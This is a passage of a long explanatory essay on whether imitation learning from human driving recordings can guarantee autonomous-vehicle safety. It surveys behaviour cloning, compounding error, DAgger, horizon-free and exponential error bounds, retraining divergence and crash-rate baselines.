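# Can learning from recorded human driving guarantee the worst-case safety of autonomous vehicles?

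## What is learned from recorded driving, and what a guarantee would have to say

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for at least part of a journey. Cameras and other sensors measure its surroundings, software plans what to do next, and motors carry out the plan at the wheels and brakes. The vehicle's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into a driving action or a planned path. Engineers wrote much of that rule by hand in vehicles descended from those in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 robot race run by the US military's research agency. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* that hand-written planning breaks down in complex traffic. Their company, Wayve, instead uses one neural network for most of the sensing and planning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values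 that a computer adjusts to fit data.

Imitation learning uses recordings of a demonstrator to train a policy to act as the demonstrator did. Recordings of people driving are an obvious source of such data.

### From a recorded moment to a policy

Suppose someone drives a car fitted with cameras down a residential street at 25 miles per hour. The driver turns the wheel two degrees away from a van at the kerb ahead and lifts off the accelerator. Ten times a second, a computer in the car stores the camera images, the speed, and the positions of the wheel and pedals. Each stored instant becomes a training example, with the images and speed as the input, usually along with the direction of the planned route. The target is the driver's steering and braking, though some developers instead use the path the car followed over the next few seconds.

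Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats these examples as an ordinary prediction problem. Write o for the sensor readings at a recorded moment, a for what the driver did, and π for the policy. Training adjusts the network's values to make this quantity small:

(1/N) × the sum, over all N recorded moments, of the error between π(o) and a

If the network outputs a steering angle of half a degree where the driver steered two degrees, the training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to narrow the gap, then moves on to other examples. A thousand hours of driving, sampled ten times a second, provides 36 million examples.

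The quantity is an average. An emergency that lasts three seconds contributes 30 examples out of 36 million, fewer than one in a million, so a policy could get all 30 badly wrong and still have an excellent average. Developers can give rare moments extra weight, but only if somebody recorded them.

Training also differs from driving in that the recording stays the same whatever the network proposes. On the road, the vehicle operates in closed loop, meaning that the policy's own actions determine the situations it meets next. If the network steers a little too close to the van, the next images come from a position that the human driver never occupied. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use, caused here by the policy's own actions. One small error can lead to larger ones, which researchers call compounding error.

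### Other uses of the same recordings

Developers can use recorded driving to forecast what other road users will do, as well as to copy the driver. If the cameras recorded a cyclist, for example, a developer can use the first second of the cyclist's track as the input and the next few seconds as the target. The forecast then goes to a planner, which may be entirely hand-written. Hawke and colleagues note that companies including Waymo and Lyft have released public datasets for this purpose since 2018, and take this as a sign that the industry found prediction and planning to be its bottleneck. They add that what the cyclist does next depends partly on what the vehicle does, so a forecast made separately from the plan will always contain some error.

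Recordings can also supply numbers for a safety rule. A rule such as "keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes" can't be applied until somebody sets a response time and a braking strength. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), for example, describes a model of how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent, which the company uses as a benchmark for its vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows how such numbers enter a calculation. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, it assumes a delay of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. The pedestrian can then cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so a vehicle has to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. The three researchers, who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, want regulators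 to set such values.

This last use is better suited to a guarantee because its assumptions are explicit. If the assumed limit on pedestrian acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, a critic can object that some children accelerate faster. A cloned policy's assumptions about pedestrians are harder to challenge because they are encoded somewhere among millions of network values.

### One child, three strengths of claim

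On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a parked SUV during morning drop-off at a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo robotaxi with no one at the wheel struck the child, who had minor injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation.

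A developer could make claims of very different strength about this scene.

An average-case claim is about the expected rate of errors or crashes over a stated distribution of driving. An example is the claim that a fleet injures fewer pedestrians per million miles than human drivers do over a year in a given city. This can be true even if the fleet responds worse than people do when a child steps out from behind a van, as long as it does better often enough in other situations.

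A probabilistic guarantee uses proof or statistics to set an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe event. For example, a developer might show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous vehicle strikes a pedestrian in at most one in ten million passes of a parked vehicle. A fleet that makes a hundred million such passes a year could strike ten people a year and remain within the limit. The limit also holds only for passes like those in the test, so a limit based on midday tests would not apply when the vehicle drives past a school at drop-off time.

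A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no unsafe event occurs in any situation that satisfies stated assumptions. What it covers therefore depends on those assumptions. As an illustration, suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, never less than d metres in front of the bumper. Assume also that the vehicle starts to brake within half a second and that the brakes deliver at least 6 metres per second squared. A vehicle moving at v metres per second then needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop, and it cannot hit the child as long as that distance is less than d. If d is 5 metres, the vehicle can travel at about 12 miles per hour. If d is 1 metre, it can travel at about 3.5. At 17 miles per hour, it needs 8.6 metres to stop. The proof is easy, but extending it to children who appear closer to the bumper requires the vehicle to pass every parked van very slowly. The half-second limit also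 assumes that the sensors and software detect the child at all. When a learned network does the detecting, the evidence for that assumption is usually statistical, so the worst-case guarantee depends on a probabilistic claim.

The Santa Monica collision does not by itself refute any of these claims. One crash is consistent with a claim about an average, and nearly always with a limit on probability. It is also consistent with a worst-case proof if the child appeared closer than the proof assumed, although parents could then reasonably question the proof's value. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) instead compares the vehicle with a human driver. The vehicle braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and Waymo estimates, using a model, that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. The energy of an impact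 grows with the square of speed, so that is a large difference. But the comparison appears to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed. The Los Angeles Times, citing NHTSA, reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have approached more slowly.

### Why no driver can promise absolute safety

No guarantee of safety can be free of assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and they show with a single picture that nobody can achieve this. A car is travelling on a multi-lane road with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Any of them could swerve or brake into it, so no action available to its driver rules out a collision. If it slows, the car behind may hit it, and if it holds its speed, a car beside it may still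 move across.

The three researchers argue that a car can avoid being boxed in only by staying parked, because every highway with more than two lanes produces this situation sooner or later. The argument applies equally to a person, a hand-written program and a cloned policy, so the problem is not specific to learning from recordings.

Every worst-case guarantee on a shared road includes assumptions about other people. Human drivers constantly make such assumptions, for example that an oncoming lorry will stay in its lane, because a driver who prepared for the extreme worst case from everyone could not drive at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to express the reasonable assumptions mathematically in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The debate is then about which assumptions are reasonable and how often real traffic breaks them.

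### Two meanings of a stable policy

People who ask whether training produces a "stable" policy may have either of two properties in mind.

Training converges if the policies it produces settle towards a single policy as developers add data and retrain. A developer who retrains every month can check for convergence by giving the old and new networks the same images and measuring how much their outputs differ. If the differences shrink towards zero, training is converging.

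A driving policy is closed-loop stable if a disturbed vehicle returns towards its intended path instead of drifting further away. If a gust pushes the car 20 centimetres off the centre of its lane, one policy might shrink the offset by a tenth at every decision, to 18 centimetres, then 16.2, and so on. Another might increase it by 5 per cent at every decision. At ten decisions a second, the second policy would put the car a metre off centre in a little over three seconds.

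Neither property implies the other. Training could converge on the policy whose offset grows, and every retraining would then reproduce the same dangerous behaviour. Alternatively, each month's network might hold its lane well, while the clearance it leaves beside a parked van jumps between one metre and one and a half from month to month. Even a vehicle with both properties can be unsafe, because the path it follows precisely every month may pass too close to the van.

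### What changes after training

Convergence also requires a fixed target, and little about driving stays fixed. Councils move lane markings and build roundabouts, and road works close a lane overnight. Rain blurs camera images and lengthens stopping distances, so it affects both the network's input and the results of its actions. Other drivers change their habits too, perhaps in response to autonomous vehicles. People who find that robotaxis always give way may start pulling out in front of them. Hawke and colleagues foresee that regulators might allow shorter following distances on largely automated roads, where there would be no human experts left to record driving that way.

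The vehicle changes as well. A new camera model renders colours differently, and a camera mounted ten centimetres higher shifts the whole scene in the image, although the street is the same. Hawke and colleagues list adaptation to new sensors and vehicle types among the unsolved challenges for learned driving. Developers replace software far more often than cameras, and an update can leave a fault in place or introduce one. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's cars still drive past the stop signs of school buses after a 2025 software recall.

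Developers avoid some of this variation by restricting the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. A domain that excludes snow, for example, can still be affected by road works, new habits and new software. It can also include conditions that never appeared in the training recordings.

### The human baseline

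Average-case claims usually compare the vehicle with human drivers. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 36,297 fatal crashes, with 39,254 deaths, over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles in the United States. That is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 91 million miles.

Converting this to a rate per hour requires an average speed. Drivers covered 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, or about 31 miles per hour, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025). At that speed, the human rate is about 3.4 fatal crashes per 10 million hours, or one in 2.9 million hours, which is roughly 8,000 years of driving at an hour a day. Dividing the crashes by the survey's national total of 96 billion hours gives 3.8 per 10 million, because the survey's mileage total is about a tenth lower than the official one.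 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a rounder figure of one per million hours, which makes human drivers look about three times as dangerous as they now are.

The baseline can mislead in two ways. First, it counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved. NHTSA reports 11,367 alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes, 20 per cent of all drivers in them, which implies about 57,000 drivers in 36,297 crashes. The rate of involvement per vehicle is therefore about 1.6 times the crash rate, and a fleet operator that counts every crash its vehicles are in should use the higher rate. Second, the baseline includes the worst human driving. Crashes with a drunk driver accounted for 30 per cent of deaths and crashes involving speeding for 29 per cent, with some overlap. A vehicle that only matches this average may well be more dangerous than a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit.

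The human average is also improving. The national rate fell from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). If that estimate holds, a fleet that matched the human death rate in 2024 and has not improved since would now have a higher death rate than human drivers.

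## Mathematical results on copying a driver

A policy with a small error on recorded driving may make larger errors on the road, even if the roads, sensors, software and other people's habits all stay as they were in the recordings. Researchers have proved results that range from no growth of error with the length of the drive to exponential growth. The results differ mainly in their measure of error and their assumptions about recovering from a mistake.

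### A good driver never shows how to recover

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its 30 outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training it in about five minutes while a person drove the van at 4 miles per hour. It could then steer the van on its own at up to 20 miles per hour.

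The human driver kept the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings did not include the view from half a metre too far right or the steering needed to bring the van back. When the network drove, it would sometimes stray from the centre, and its training had not covered how to recover. A more skilful driver makes this problem worse, because the recordings contain even fewer corrections.

To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau used software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, the software calculated the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been aiming for. A variant in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* uses sideways shifts only, in steps of 25 centimetres.

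The examples of recovery therefore came from an engineer's geometry, not from the driver. The geometry works for a van slightly out of place on an empty road, but it can't show how an oncoming driver would react to a van 1.25 metres over the centre line.

ALVINN also had a failure that training on shifted images did not fix. The network learned to drive well in one direction on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, but it swerved from side to side in the other direction. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied on the position of the ditch. Relying on the ditch kept the network's error small on the recordings, where the ditch was on the right, but didn't work when the van turned round and the ditch was on the left.

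### How errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a theorem about the recovery problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the horizon, the number of decisions in a drive. Let e be the policy's error rate on the recordings, which is the probability that it chooses a different action from the driver, averaged over decisions. Each decision on the road has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a dangerous action.

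The argument divides a drive at the policy's first mistake. Until then, the policy has done exactly what the driver would have done, so it meets the same situations as in the recordings and its measured error rate applies. After the mistake, the vehicle may be in a situation the driver never encountered, where that error rate no longer applies. In the worst case, every remaining decision incurs a loss of 1.

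Let e₁ be the error probability at the first decision, e₂ at the second, and so on. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision t is at most eₜ, and at most T decisions are left to go wrong. The extra cost of the drive is therefore at most

T × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T × Te = T²e

because e is the average of the individual probabilities, so they add up to Te.

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving contains 600 decisions, so T is 600. An error rate e of 0.00001 means one wrong decision in 100,000, or about one in 2.8 hours. If errors did not compound, the policy would make 600 × 0.00001 = 0.006 errors a minute on average. The theorem's upper limit is 600² × 0.00001 = 3.6. For an hour of driving, the two figures are 0.36 and 12,960. For drives longer than 2.8 hours, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds the number of decisions in the drive.

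The figure of 3.6 is an average over minutes that can differ greatly. It arises if the policy has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting the first decision wrong, and then gets all 600 wrong, but drives perfectly in the other 99.4 per cent of minutes. Compounding multiplies the harm that follows a first mistake but doesn't change the chance of making one, which remains at most 0.6 per cent a minute.

This limit is tight. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an imitation problem in which the extra cost does grow as T²e. It also gives a formula, due to Kääriäinen, for the number of mistakes made by a predictor that takes its own previous output as its next input. With the numbers above, the formula gives about 1.8 mistakes a minute, which is half the limit because the first mistake is equally likely at any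 point and on average leaves half the minute for further mistakes.

Although neither example is about a road, they prove that a low error rate on recordings cannot, by itself, rule out quadratic growth. Whether that growth occurs in a particular car depends on what happens after the car makes a mistake.

### DAgger and the price of one mistake

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects the missing recovery examples from the driver.

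1. The driver drives, and a computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the computer stores every situation it gets into.
3. The driver labels each of those situations with the action he or she would have taken.
4. The computer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best on a validation test.

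If the policy drifts right in the second round, the third policy learns from images taken too far to the right, each paired with the steering a person would apply there.

The three researchers tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where a kart can fall off either side. They gave DAgger about one lap of new data per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell. Ordinary behaviour cloning did not improve as the human player recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

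DAgger's theorem replaces one factor of T with a number u, which is the most that one wrong decision by the policy can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the policy's error rate is e in the situations its own driving leads to, the extra cost of a drive is at most uTe.

The proof compares a series of drives in which the policy hands over to the expert after one decision, two decisions, and so on up to T. Each drive differs from the one before in only one decision, which the policy makes instead of the expert. The policy's choice differs from the expert's with a small probability e, and when it does, it makes the rest of the drive worse by at most u. Adding up the T differences gives a total of at most uTe.

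If an expert could always correct a mistake within two seconds (the recoverability condition), u would be at most 20, and the minute of driving above would have at most 20 × 600 × 0.00001 = 0.12 expected errors. If some mistakes cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns to 3.6.

A tenth of a second of bad steering is easy to correct on an empty road, but the condition is weakest in emergencies. At 17 miles per hour, braking a tenth of a second late adds 76 centimetres to the stopping distance, which can decide whether a car hits a child. Because u is the maximum over all the situations the policy might reach, a few such moments are enough to make it large.

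The guarantee is that at least one of the policies from the successive rounds is good, provided that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. It also assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) error function in training, which neural networks generally lack. Step 2 requires letting a partly trained policy steer, which is acceptable in a game or a simulator but hard to justify on a public road.

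### A bound without the horizon

Most developers have plenty of recorded driving but few drivers willing to label a policy's mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a policy trained only on recordings can do much better than the quadratic limit suggests, using behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and the penalty is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it assigned to the action the driver took. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001.

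Their main result concerns a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the driver's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the largest total reward a drive can earn. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

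The result depends mainly on two conditions. The driver's policy must be in the class Π, so that some setting of the network would reproduce the driver exactly, and the total reward for a drive must lie between 0 and R. If a drive earns 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise, R is 1 for a trip of any length, but if every decision earns up to 1, R equals the horizon and the limit grows linearly with it. The class must also not grow with the horizon, and it usually doesn't when a single network makes all the decisions.

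The proof treats each drive as one unit. Let ρ be the probability that the policy and the driver disagree at least once during a drive. When both are deterministic, ρ is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two drives are identical until the first disagreement. The loss of reward is then at most Rρ.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. With 600 decisions and an error rate of 0.00001, ρ is at most 0.006, and if R is 600 the loss is again at most 3.6. Foster and colleagues improve the bound on how much data it takes to make ρ small. The older analysis used n drives to limit the error rate per decision to about log|Π|/n, then multiplied by T to cover the whole drive. Foster and colleagues show that the same data limits ρ itself to about log|Π|/n, so there is no need to multiply by T.

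The guarantee is still weak by the standards of road safety. If training chooses among a million policies, about as many as 20 on-off switches can encode, and δ is 0.05, the formula becomes 140R/n. If each one-minute drive earns a reward of 1 when it ends without a crash, 14,000 recorded minutes, or 233 hours, guarantee at most one extra crash per 100 minutes. Humans have about one fatal crash per 2.9 million hours. To guarantee that copying at most doubles that rate, a developer would need about 400 million hours of recordings. Real networks have vastly more than a million possible settings. They usually learn from less data than this kind of counting predicts, but the theorem does not guarantee the same result with less data.

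Human drivers also fit both assumptions about the expert poorly. They do not steer identically each time they meet the same scene, and for an expert who varies, Foster and colleagues prove a slower rate, in which halving the error can take four times as many drives. A driver who hears a siren or feels the tyres slip is also using information that a camera-based policy lacks, so no setting of the network could match that driver exactly. If the mismatch is small only as an error rate per decision, the error is again multiplied by the horizon. Avoiding that multiplier requires the mismatch to be small under a stricter measure that compares whole drives. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still treats quadratically compounding errors as the obstacle for behaviour cloning when the expert lies outside the policy class.

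In experiments, Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking figure and an Atari player over horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and the loss of reward hardly depended on the horizon. In a simple game where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, performance became slightly worse on longer drives, which they attribute to the expert's policy becoming more complex and so harder to learn. In every task the imitator had the same network design as the expert and so could represent the expert's policy, which is the condition that human drivers are least likely to meet.

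### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

In the lane-changing game, a policy can match the expert's choice exactly because the car can only go left, go right or stay in its lane. A steering angle can take any value within a range, so a network may output 2.001 degrees when the driver steers 2. If any difference counts as a disagreement, the network could be wrong at every decision of every drive.

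Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that better training does not ensure that a learned driver matches the recorded driver's actions exactly. In one of their examples, n exact samples of a smooth function are enough to learn it to within about 1/n, yet the learned function still misses the exact value with probability 1. They therefore measure how far the learned action is from the recorded one, a distance that training can make small.

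They then study how much a small difference can grow in a setting that looks favourable. The system is stable with the expert in control and also by itself, so the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially if nobody acts. The expert makes no random choices and is smooth, meaning that slightly different situations lead to slightly different actions. The imitator has to be "simple", meaning that its average action varies smoothly and any randomness it adds is the same in every situation. An ordinary cloned network with a smooth output fits this description.

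Even so, in some systems every such imitator performs badly. Its error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05 to the power of the horizon, multiplied by the best error achievable on the recordings, up to a fixed ceiling. The badly behaved policy in the previous section drifted a metre off centre in about three seconds because its error grew at this rate, 5 per cent per decision. Ignoring the constants and the ceiling, an error of 0.00001 would reach 1 after 236 decisions, or 24 seconds at ten decisions a second. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, so a better training algorithm does not help as long as the policy it produces is simple.

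### Two systems that look the same

The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, whose recordings are indistinguishable in the part relevant to the proof. Two numbers, v and h, describe the state of each system, with h corresponding to ALVINN's distance from the centre of the road. In the recordings, v takes many values, but h is always zero because both experts keep it there.

From the recordings, the imitator can learn how to respond to v, which both experts do in the same way, but not how to respond to the hidden number h. If its response to h is a × h, then after each decision h is multiplied by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. (The values 1.5 and −0.875 come from setting an adjustable parameter in the construction to one half.) A disturbance dies away only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

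| Imitator's response to h | Multiplier in system 1 | Multiplier in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first expert's, a = −1.5 | 0 | −2.375 |
| The second expert's, a = 0.875 | 2.375 | 0 |
| None, a = 0 | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| Best compromise, a = −0.3125 | 1.19 | −1.19 |

System 1 requires *a* < −0.5 and system 2 requires *a* > −0.125, so no value of *a* works for both. Each expert is safe in their own system but would be disastrous in the other.

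System 1 is stable when left alone because v pulls h back towards zero. The expert's response to v cancels that pull, but the expert also corrects h directly. An imitator that copies only the visible response to v, with no response to h, fails because it removes the natural correction without replacing it.

The argument now needs only a small disturbance to move h away from zero. The full proof creates one by starting some drives in a region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The imitator can learn the curve only approximately, and its small error there disturbs h at the first step.

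The argument depends on the imitator not knowing which system it is in. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that someone who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Carmakers know how a car responds to its steering wheel, so the theorem applies poorly to plain lane-keeping. It may apply better to other people's reactions. If a vehicle edges out at a junction, one approaching driver might brake and another might speed up. Recordings of a careful driver who never edged out that far would contain neither reaction.

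### Unstable systems and ways out

The result is worse if the system is unstable without the expert's corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then double at every decision, up to a ceiling, for every possible imitator that learns only from recordings, including policies that are random, abrupt or able to remember the whole drive. An error of 0.00001 that doubles at every decision exceeds 1 after 17 decisions, or 1.7 seconds. The proof applies only to systems whose state takes many numbers to describe. For a horizon of 600 decisions, it requires at least 57 numbers, and a description of a busy street could easily have that many.

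For systems that are stable by themselves, several techniques can avoid the exponential growth of errors, at least in the systems built for the proof. One is action chunking, where the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. During that time the policy cannot react to its own errors, and the system's stability makes them shrink. In a simulation of the difficult system, chunks of four or eight actions worked much better than ordinary behaviour cloning. The cloned policy got worse in use even as its error on held-out recordings fell, and over long runs it did worse than random actions.

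Chunking delays a vehicle's reaction to changes on the street. At ten decisions a second, a vehicle that commits to eight actions drives for 0.8 seconds without new information. At 25 miles per hour, it covers nearly 9 metres in that time, which matters if a child steps out.

A diffusion policy is another possible way to avoid the problem. It generates an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, so the amount and kind of randomness can depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain why this might help. The imitator does not know whether an offset needs a push to the left or the right, so it picks one at random. Half the time the push cancels the offset completely, and otherwise the offset more than doubles. After ten decisions the offset has vanished in all but one run in 1,024. If an uncorrected offset grows by 5 per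 cent per decision, the offset in that remaining run is about 1,700 times its original size. The average penalty stays low because the theorem caps the penalty for any one run, however large the offset becomes, so a low average does not rule out a very bad worst case.

A policy with memory can do better in the same example. It can infer which system it is in from how the offset responded to its last action, and then correct the offset directly.

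The remaining way to avoid exponential error growth is to change the data. If the recorded situations cover the region around the expert's usual path smoothly and without gaps, plain behaviour cloning is enough. The errors on the recordings are then multiplied by a factor that grows only in proportion to the horizon. This holds even if the system is unstable by itself, provided the expert can stabilise it. Random disturbances to the expert's actions can produce this kind of coverage, and ALVINN's shifted images were an early attempt to imitate it in software.

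### Why the theorems agree

The results appear to conflict because they use different measures of error. The table's last column gives the largest factor by which driving can multiply the error in the second column, where T is the horizon.

| Result | Error it starts from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Expected number of decisions per recorded drive where the policy's choice differs | T |
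| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | The same number, in situations the policy reaches itself | u, the cost of one mistake |
| Foster and colleagues | Mismatch between the probabilities of whole drives | 4R, with R the cap on total reward |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, simple imitator | Size of the difference in action, added up over a drive | At least 1.05 to the power T, times a constant, in the worst system |
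| Simchowitz and colleagues, well-spread data | The same size of difference | Proportional to T |

Foster and colleagues measure the mismatch between drives with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to every possible drive. It ranges from 0 if the policies always agree to 2 if their drives never coincide. If a driver and a policy both steer without randomness but differ by a hundredth of a degree, their drives never coincide exactly, so the distance is 2 and the theorem's bound on the loss is 8R. That is more than the total reward available, so the theorem is true but gives no useful guarantee in this case. If the error is instead measured by the size of the steering difference, it is only a hundredth of a degree, and the exponential result describes what might happen to the policy.

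Rounding steering angles to one-degree steps does not solve the problem. The policy could then match the driver's rounded choice exactly, but Simchowitz and colleagues note that the rounding error is itself a small difference in action and can also compound exponentially.

The exponential result concerns the worst system in a family, so it does not predict what an ordinary car will do. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues cloned had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the horizon. For a developer, the most useful result may be a lemma by Simchowitz and colleagues that connects error to closed-loop stability. Suppose that disturbances shrink by a tenth at every decision when the learned policy is in control, and that the policy's output never changes faster than its input. The extra cost of a drive of any length is then at most 30 times the total difference between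 the policy's actions and the driver's along the driver's own route. The lemma requires the vehicle to be stable under the imitator. Stability under the human driver is not enough, and recordings alone may not show whether the vehicle would be stable under the imitator. Certified controllers are designed to establish that stability by other means.

### What the favourable theorems bound

All the reassuring results above limit an expected penalty, averaged over the drives a policy might make. Such a limit can support a probabilistic guarantee, because the chance of at least one crash in a drive never exceeds the expected number of crashes. It cannot show that the chance is zero. In these papers, "worst case" refers to the worst system or the worst way of scoring a drive, and the results still average over the moments of driving.

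The limits on error are also relative to the driver, so a perfect copy of a driver who passes schools too fast has an error of zero. The theorems assume that the vehicle and its surroundings respond in use as they did during recording. They give no guarantee in the rain for a policy trained on dry roads. Whether repeated retraining converges as such conditions change is a separate mathematical problem.

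Even in an unchanging world, these limits apply only to average performance, so they cannot rule out a policy that always fails in some rare situation. A guarantee of at most one extra crash per million drives would be far stronger than anything the results above could give from realistic amounts of data. A policy could still meet it while hitting every child who runs out from behind a parked van, if that happens in only one drive in ten million.

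## Mathematical results on learning while the world changes

Standard theorems support the expectation that retraining on more recordings brings each policy closer to a final one, but only under two assumptions. The first is that every example comes from the same probability distribution, so next year's images are as likely to show a roundabout as last year's. The second is that the relationship between the sensor readings and the correct action stays fixed. Driving violates both assumptions, and different changes violate them in different ways.

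### A new road, a moved camera and a software update

Suppose a council replaces a crossroads with a roundabout. The right action for each image may be the same as before, but images of roundabouts, once rare, become common. This breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, and the policy's errors on roundabouts now add more to its average error.

Moving a car's camera can change the correct action for a given image. If a mechanic refits the camera 20 centimetres further left, a car in the centre of its lane records the image it would previously have recorded when 20 centimetres too far left. The correct response to that image was to steer right, but now it is to drive straight on. Training the policy on more of the old recordings reinforces the incorrect response.

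The effect of a software update that weakens the brakes depends on what the policy outputs. If it outputs a pedal position, the right position for each image has changed, just as with the camera. If it outputs a desired deceleration and another component works the brakes, the right output may stay the same, but the car now stops further along the road. In that case the update has changed the dynamics, which are how each situation follows from the previous situation and action. In closed loop, this also changes which images the policy sees next.

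The distribution can move even if nobody touches the roads or the car, because each retrained policy drives differently and so collects different data.

### Retraining can make a policy worse

DAgger repeatedly retrains a policy on situations that the policy itself gets into, producing a series of policies. Its guarantee covers the best policy in the series, but developers often keep the last one because it has learned from the most data. In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) study value aggregation, a family of algorithms that includes DAgger, and prove that the last policy can be the worst.

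In their example, a policy is a single number x, and a drive consists of two actions. The vehicle starts at position 0, and the first action, x, takes it to position 10x. The correct second action equals the new position, 10x, but the policy can only repeat x. The penalty is the squared difference between 10x and x, so the policy x = 0 has zero penalty.

Suppose a small numerical error makes the first policy 1 instead of 0. The size of the error doesn't matter, because everything below scales with it. The vehicle goes to position 10, the expert labels that position with the action 10, and retraining produces the policy 10. That policy takes the vehicle to position 100, which the expert labels 100. The best fit to the two labels is their average, 55, and the policy after that is 220. The penalties for these four policies are 81, 8,100, about 245,000 and about 3.9 million. Each new policy is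 worse than the last, even though every retraining finds the best fit to all the data so far.

If the first action takes the vehicle to 0.5x instead of 10x, the policies are 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and they continue towards zero. The multiplier in this example is a case of what Cheng and Boots call the stability constant, which is the ratio β/α. β limits how much the slope of the training error changes when a slightly different policy collects the data, and α measures how sharply the error rises as a policy moves away from the best fit.

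The last policy converges if the ratio is below 1, but diverges in some problems if the ratio is above 1. Convergence can be very slow when the ratio is close to 1. Halving the theorem's limit on the remaining error takes twice as many rounds of retraining when the ratio is 0.5, and 32 times as many when it is 0.9.

Developers can choose the error function, which affects α, but β depends largely on the road and the vehicle. The value of β is likely to be large when a small difference in driving leads to a very different scene, for example when a car edges out at a junction.

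Cheng and Boots examine two ways to restore convergence. The first is to let the expert make a random share of the decisions while the policy collects data. For a ratio of 10 and a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, their lemma ensures convergence only if the expert makes more than 99.98 per cent of the decisions, which leaves the policy about one decision every ten drives. The second is to add the expert's recordings to the training objective with enough weight. In the diverging example, the weight must exceed 9, and the guaranteed upper bound on the last policy's error then grows about tenfold.

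Like DAgger's guarantee, these theorems assume that the training error is bowl-shaped. They also require it to curve upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere (strong convexity). Cheng and Boots point out that such algorithms have also worked well with neural networks, which don't meet this condition. The theorems therefore show a way retraining could fail, but they don't establish whether it would fail for a real car.

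### When other drivers adapt to the fleet

A fleet can also change its own data by changing how people drive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

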